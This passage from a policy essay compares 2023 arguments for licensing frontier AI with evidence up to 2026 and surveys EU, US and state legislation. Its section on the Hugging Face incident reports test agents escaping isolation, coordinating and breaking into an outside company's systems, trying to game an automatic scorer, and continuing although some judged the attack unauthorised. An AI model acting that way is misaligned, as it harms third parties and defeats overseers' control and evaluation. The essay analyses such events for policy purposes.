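This is the most damaging objection to requiring licences because of unexpected abilities, since it becomes stronger if the white paper is right. The less anyone can know about a model's abilities, the less its approval resembles the approval of a medicine. A licence could still depend on things officials can check, such as good security, thorough testing and a working system for withdrawing a model. It would then certify the developer's conduct, and a government that described it as proof of safety would mislead the public.

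The gradual approach also has a serious weakness, because a government cannot count on the first AI disaster being small enough to learn from. Particular crises helped bring about stricter drug laws, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that the worst AI risks might do damage that is hard to recover from.

### Resilience instead of permission

If officials cannot tell which models are dangerous, they could prepare society for harm from any of them. Howard reached this view by disputing the white paper's claim that, because abilities are unpredictable, regulation without enough testing before deployment may fail to prevent severe risks. He called this "a non-sequitur", arguing that developing a model is not harmful in itself because it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He concluded that governments should regulate dangerous uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI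 to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He expected AI to help find the weak points, since a system that can exploit a weakness must also be able to identify it.

Howard was only partly right about the sentence. It concerns testing before deployment, which is compatible with his view that the harm comes from use. He was right that a need for tests does not establish a need for a licence, especially not a licence to train. But he overlooked that a developer has to prevent a model from being stolen while it is still in development.

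In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard replaced his distinction between use and development with one between deployment and release, which he considered clearer. He counted a company's internal use of a model as deployment. This brought him closer to Anderljung and colleagues, who had worried about models that companies use privately, but he still criticized laws aimed at release.

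Guha and colleagues used an example to show how licensing a model could fail to prevent harm. In June 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to produce them and named companies unlikely to screen DNA orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds nothing to what a library offers, licensing it will not prevent an attack, and controls on laboratories and materials may work better. They tested only the version of ChatGPT available at the time, so their comparison doesn't show how much help a later model would give.

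Narayanan and Kapoor developed the case for resilience most fully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet had. They wanted governments to gather better evidence about AI's risks and strengthen society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They still opposed licensing, which they saw as part of a misguided attempt to limit who can have powerful AI.

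Uncertainty about what AI models will be able to do strengthens the case for some defensive measures. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a licensed model, a stolen one or none at all. But defences also require foresight. A government that screens DNA orders has prepared for one route to a biological weapon, and an unexpected ability might open up another. Broad measures such as backups and the capacity to make vaccines quickly depend less on predicting the attack, but they only reduce the damage from an attack.

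Anderljung and Korinek agreed that rules on use could address many of the problems, and supported screening DNA orders. They argued that some harms also require earlier action. For example, if a model can find unknown flaws in software, the software's makers should use it to repair those flaws before hackers get access to the model. They compared this approach to aviation, where regulators approve new aircraft but also control who flies them, how airlines maintain them and where they land.

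The software example is a strong reply because the defence depends on who gets the model first. If repairing the software takes six months, publishing the model's weights on the first day puts attackers and defenders on equal terms. A company could delay the release voluntarily, but a competitor might not. A regulator could make both wait if it learned of the danger in time and had the legal authority to order a delay. It could do this without licensing every frontier model.

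Anderljung and Korinek also described conditions under which they would favour different rules. If small and perhaps open models came to dominate, regulators might have to focus on how people use AI. If AI proved less risky than they expected, the burdens on developers should fall. If progress slowed, governments could more often wait for harm before responding. Their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore partly factual, and evidence from later models could settle that part.

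Advocates of resilience, like critics who raise the objections about expertise and drug approval, accept that abilities are uncertain but dispute what governments should do about it. Their case for spending on defences and evidence first is convincing, because these help against foreign, stolen and open models that a national licence would not reach. Their case for giving up control over release is less convincing, because defences take time to build, and governments cannot gain that time by delaying release once a developer has published a model's weights.

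## How the three problems fared against later models, 2023 to 2026

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 about models that did not yet exist. By late 2026 companies had built several generations of them, which provide evidence for and against the 2023 claims. If developers cannot forecast abilities, later models should have exceeded expectations in particular skills, even where average progress was steady. If testers miss dangerous behaviour, some of it should have been discovered outside the tests meant to find it. If the other claims are also right, determined users should still be getting past safeguards, and models as good as the best ones should have reached the public quickly.

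### A steady average that changed speed

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI used record-setting models up to 9 June 2026 to project that a new leader on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 167.

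The projection was off by less than two points, but the interval is almost nine points wide, which equals more than seven months of progress at the current rate.

The same method would have failed two years earlier. Models without the new reasoning training had improved by only about 6 points a year. On that slower trend, a new leader in mid-December 2024 should have scored between about 129 and 139, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Extending the slower trend to September 2026 gives about 145, some 20 points too low. Epoch AI fitted that trend to models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had even less data.

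The break is hard to date even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90% acceleration in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. It loosely links the change to those models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Average progress has therefore been predictable as long as training methods stayed broadly the same. A regulator relying on the trend in early 2024 would have expected much weaker models than those that arrived.

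### Particular abilities that beat forecasts

The white paper's claim was about particular abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
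| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The largest miss, 20 percentage points, was on the cybersecurity test, the only one of the five that directly measures an ability governments worry about. That result may still have been foreseeable. Judging by the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, Epoch AI thought some had not extrapolated the existing trend and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, so a more typical group might have missed by more.

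A panel of specialists did worse at forecasting progress on hard programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median forecast was about five years too late. But the test had only 15 problems. The 2026 forecast amounted to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader of the institute's article pointed out that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

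The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more detailed evidence on cyberattacks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the figure was about 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

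It is hard to tell how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, because they could complete nearly all of the test's tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. AISI could not say whether the two results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

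The surprise in these cases was how quickly the abilities developed. Shevlane and colleagues had listed cyber-offence among the abilities to watch in May 2023, and it was widely monitored. A government that had planned for capable hacking models, but expected them a year or two later, would still have been unprepared when they arrived.

### Predicting a task from smaller models

Outside forecasters do not have a developer's private data, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence about what a developer could know. More direct evidence comes from research on whether small training runs predict a large model's performance on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

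Some of the other 61% might still be predictable with a more complicated curve, but a developer would have to know which curve to use before training the large model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a method that assumes no fixed formula, but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and takes a position between the two sides of the 2023 dispute over emergence. A carefully chosen score removes some of the irregularity, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued, but not all of it. The review also describes a promising 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If developers keep the training data the same, a model's loss on that data corresponds closely to what it can do, even when they change its size, design or how it divides text into tokens. Since developers can predict the loss, they could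 use it to predict abilities.

Keeping the data fixed is hard in practice, because developers change it from one model to the next. The result also covers only pre-training, while much of the progress since 2024 seems to have come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Wei had called it an open question whether a smooth measure could predict a strict one. It now seems that it can, with qualifications, when the data is fixed, but developers still have no general method for predicting the dangerous abilities a regulator would ask about.

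### Dangers that testers found in time

In cybersecurity, the two best-known cases count against the claim that testers miss dangerous abilities, because in both, specialists looked for a particular danger and found it before the public had access. AISI examined Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, two days before the release began.

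The tests also had limits that Anderljung and colleagues would have recognised. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with some access to them, so success there does not mean that it could break into a well-defended bank. Other limits make the tests understate what models can do. To compare models over time, AISI allows each one only 2.5 million tokens per task. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and it thought that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get better performance from a model than the headline result shows.

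A result can also go out of date quickly. After AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the same model. This version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that an important jump in ability can happen without a new model release. This supports the white paper's advice to reassess a model at each significant update, and it is a problem for any licence that covers a model by name.

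### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious surprise of the period came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they reached it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

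OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal team notices such activity around this time |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents disables the shared service, and security staff open an investigation |
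| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. Agents get out again and set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its own agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

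At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied what happened from 7 to 13 July. They counted about 1,200 agents and about 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI (2026) at first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce answers and spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept these as honestly earned. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI later added that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the agents gained nothing from this work.

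Task difficulty seems to have mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents responsible had also received unusually large amounts of compute for reasoning.

Whether the incident confirms the unexpected capabilities problem depends on what counts as a capability. OpenAI knew that the models could hack, since it was running the test to find out how well. It did not expect them to hack a real company, nor did it expect separate agents to find each other and divide up the work. The cooperation comes closest to an unexpected ability. According to OpenAI, it let the agents achieve far more than any one of them could have alone, and a test of a single agent would not have shown it. Hacking a real company was unexpected behaviour, which belongs more to the problem of controlling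 a model than to that of knowing its abilities.

Some of the activity was detectable. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. An internal team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people handling the July outage did not know how much it mattered. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better monitoring and better communication between teams might have stopped the agents weeks earlier, without any advance in the science of testing.

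Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that AI had gone rogue, which he thought took some of the blame off OpenAI. People had decided to switch off certain safeguards, he told the Associated Press in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He was right about responsibility, but a company that wants to know how well a model can hack has to stop it from refusing, as OpenAI did. Safety then depends on the isolation of the test environment, and a model whose abilities have been underestimated is the most likely to escape it. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which the 2023 proposals treated as a remedy, had themselves become a source of danger.

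### What a deployment licence would have missed

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, so a deployment licence would never have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that July, played a smaller part, but a licensing official reviewing it for release would have had no reason to examine the internal model.

Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this gap when they suggested a development licence. The incident is much better evidence for their concern than anything available in 2023, because it shows that an unreleased model can harm an outside company without anybody stealing it.

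The case for requiring official permission before training is weaker, because the first note between agents appeared on 12 May, after training had begun. An official deciding in April could have inspected the isolation of the test systems and asked who would read the alerts, but could not have known that the agents would start to cooperate. The useful chances to halt the work came later, in late May, when agents first reached the internet, and on 5 July, before the tests resumed.

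Duties that apply during development fit these dates better. A law could require a company to isolate and monitor its most capable models, report serious incidents within days, and stop a run when an agent gets out. A development licence would also let an official stop a company that refuses to cooperate, simply by suspending its permission. OpenAI voluntarily quarantined the model and delayed its largest training runs, so this case does not show how often governments would need that power. It is also a single incident, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company or investigators it invited.

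### Safeguards and the people they block

The deployment safety problem concerned models that customers can use. The most useful independent evidence on it comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, although some newer and better-protected models took them much longer. The safeguards thus stop casual misusers and slow down skilled ones. That is progress since 2023, but a developer would need more reliable safeguards for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

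OpenAI had deliberately weakened or removed these safeguards for its tests, so the incident at Hugging Face does not show how well they work. It is relevant to the other half of the problem, that a model may not do what its developer intends. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. One of them paused, then continued after another agent told it to and set a deadline. Training had evidently given the agents some representation of the limits on their task without making them keep to those limits.

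Hugging Face's defenders also faced the trade-off between good and bad uses that Anderljung and colleagues had described. To analyse the attack, they needed a model that would work with malicious material. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that safety restrictions made commercially available models from OpenAI and Anthropic unusable for this. The company used a Chinese open model instead. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, argued that defenders need access to nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes, according to WTOP News.

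OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. Such a programme establishes who is asking and why, information that is missing when a model refuses a request. It works best when the company approves defenders before an attack begins.

### Whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory

The evidence is mixed on biological weapons, the white paper's most prominent example of severe harm. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated a model's risk as "high" if, among other things, the model gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a biological, chemical or similar threat. Respondents to the survey on 2025 gave a 30% chance that a model would reach this level that year. Epoch AI counted the level as reached and wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the condition.

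A randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 participants gave a more reassuring result. Access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on the primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome measure. A benchmark of biological knowledge can't replace such a trial, because a person with good written instructions may still fail in the laboratory. The trial is the best evidence so far for the view that the need for practical skill protects society from most would-be weapon makers.

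A trial of this size can miss a substantial effect, however. If it has two equal groups and 20% of the people without a model succeed, about 40% of those with a model would have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Models have also improved since. OpenAI's o3-pro, which led Epoch AI's index in June 2025, scored 147.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 a year later. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 had not already made novices dangerous, but weak evidence about later models.

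### How quickly open models catch up

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly matched a new result within one to two years. For open-weight models, Epoch AI estimated a lag behind the best models of about four months in 2026. The scores and release dates published by Epoch AI allow a rough check:

| Open-weight model | Released | Index score | First model to score at least as high | Lag |
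|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The lag has not shrunk steadily, since DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the frontier than any of the three later models. Each score is also uncertain. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind if its true score is at the lower end of its 90% interval, and less than three months behind if it is at the upper end.

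An average score does not show whether an open model has caught up in a dangerous skill. AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newer figure is close to the estimate for overall ability, so hacking ability does not seem to spread to open models much more slowly.

This undermines the white paper's suggested 12 months of close monitoring for uncertain models. If that period had started for GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, anyone could have downloaded a model with a similar overall score within five months. Monitoring the closed model would still help show what the open one might soon do, and four months is enough to repair some software. Once the open model was available, though, withdrawing the closed one would do little to keep the ability from people who want to misuse it.

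These figures all reflect developers who chose to publish models they had built themselves, not theft. American security rules alone can't prevent developers from doing this.

### A verdict on each claim

| Claim from 2023 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot forecast a model's abilities before training | Largely right for particular abilities. Wrong for average performance, except when training methods change |
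| Testers can miss what a finished model can do | Right about behaviour and cooperation that nobody was looking for. In cybersecurity, testers found the main danger before general release |
| A model's abilities can grow after its first tests | Right. A newer version and larger computing budgets both produced markedly better results |
| Developers cannot reliably keep a deployed model from causing harm | Right, although getting past the best safeguards now takes much more work |
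| Models and their abilities spread quickly | Right about open models, which caught up faster than the white paper's one to two years. Untested here for theft |
| Frontier models could pose severe risks to public safety | Well supported for cyberattacks. Unproven for biological weapons made by novices |

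## From proposals to law, October 2023 to December 2026

Governments first adopted the less restrictive proposals from 2023. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws requiring developers to report on their most capable models or write down how they manage severe risks. None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. In Washington, the debate had shifted to a different power, which would let the government stop a model after its release without requiring the company to get permission beforehand.

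### Reporting and registration

The first binding rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, six days after the statement by Bengio and colleagues. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the white paper's example figure. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

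The order required companies to report but did not restrict what they did afterwards. Any president could also revoke it, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule.

The European Union put its reporting duty in a statute, which is harder to undo. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" and places stricter duties on its developer. A company can try to show that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If it fails, it must meet the stricter duties, but the model is not banned.

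New York will register companies under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's November 2026 survey of American rules. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress on 23 July 2026 that would create a similar national register. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement falls short of a licence to train and release models, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete one. A company that fails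 to file would pay $10,000 a day, which is little for a business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI.

Bengio and colleagues had wanted developers to register each frontier system and keep its entry current for the system's lifetime. The bill's register lists companies rather than models, so officials could use it to find whom to contact about a dangerous model but would need other reports to find similar models.

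### From safety standards to published plans

Anderljung and colleagues had imagined experts agreeing on good practice, which governments would later make compulsory. California tried something close to this with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

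Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. His objection is a reason to add other tests for which models to cover, but the veto left California with no rule for models of any size.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law lists topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, but largely lets the company decide how to address them. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but if the framework promises little, there is little to enforce. Two developers can therefore put very different amounts of effort into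 looking for unknown abilities and both comply.

The AI Act goes further by requiring a developer whose model poses a systemic risk to test it, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance.

Other American states had less success. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

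The FRONTIER Act would bring American law closer to the white paper's idea of a standard. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak plan of its own. The bill uses both computing power and company size to decide whom to regulate. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning, and applies most duties only to developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds.

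| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

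The hypothetical developer of Heron spends $400 million a year, or $1.2 billion over three years. It would count as large if it earned enough, but it would still be far from the top tier.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the under secretary to take better algorithms into account, but the under secretary could respond only by covering fewer models. If a developer matched a known dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law before these duties applied.

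### Who checks the developer

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company followed its safety plan, which is easier than judging whether the plan was good enough. California has a registry for AI auditors, which helps developers find an auditor but does not itself require them to hire one.

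The FRONTIER Act includes both kinds of check. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

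One clause of the bill would give the verifier seven days to send a new report if new information or "emergent model capabilities" meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. A discovery would trigger this report, whereas the white paper had asked for reassessment every three months or so and after significant changes. The checks would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

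The government would license the verifiers, not the models. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. That is plausible for testing methods. Fathom also hopes that verifiers would be accountable for results, but this is less clear because catastrophes are rare, and a poor verifier might keep a clean record for years.

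The bill is weakest on what happens after a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier or to send these reports, but not for leaving a dangerous gap open. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but otherwise the government could force a change only once the risk was imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps earlier.

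### Stopping a model in Europe and the United States

The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closer than any others enacted in Europe or the United States to the strong supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues described.

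Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American restrictions under export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Two and a half years earlier, Anderljung and Korinek had been unsure what officials could do about a dangerous release. The suspension showed that the government could act quickly under an existing law, although it had no law written for this purpose. But export law has no test for when a model is too dangerous for customers at home.

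The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk has to come from the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

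The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding based on the facts at that time. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before any renewal. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

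This power would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face unless OpenAI had reported earlier signs. The bill requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until about a week after it ended. But the bill also counts "loss of control" as an incident, even if nobody is harmed. If the team that noticed agents on the internet in late May had recognised this as a loss of control, a report could have reached officials about six weeks before the attack.

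The AI Kill Switch Act fits that case less well. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

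### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill among lawmakers. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk.

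Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets the threshold for harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The main difference is that Commerce could not order a halt itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

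Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from an official who uses a safety power to punish it for other reasons. Anthropic had some reason to want this, since the Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and then restricted its models in June. But the requirement would delay action in an emergency, because Commerce would have to persuade a court before it could stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

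The House bill would also limit other officials, though less broadly. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That wording seems to allow an export-control order issued for another reason.

Companies also made promises that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. An October opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, dismissed the accord as voluntary and non-binding. The accord is both, and it gives officials no power to stop a release if a signatory breaks its commitment.

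### What Congress had done by December

None of these federal bills had become law by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. To avoid sending one bill through as many as eight committees, they split most of it into 11 bills and put the rules for frontier models in a separate one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December.

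State law was the hardest point. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The July bill's block has no time limit but covers narrower subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the bill's targets.

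The bill would replace current state laws with a federal system that does not exist yet. It would also block state rules that require a developer to obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, where those rules concern catastrophic risk. If Congress passed this text, states probably could not try out licensing for frontier models.

After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished in early January will have to start again.

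### Whether anyone requires a licence

Neither the European Union nor any of the American laws described here requires a company to get official permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model. China comes closest to requiring it for release. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. But much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, and the rule covers only public services, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without this check.

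Some American bills have come close to requiring a licence. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power (bill text, U.S. Congress), but it did not pass. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed requiring the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Compulsory government testing is most of what a deployment licence involves. Whether the proposal amounts to one depends on whether a developer could still release a model after bad test results.

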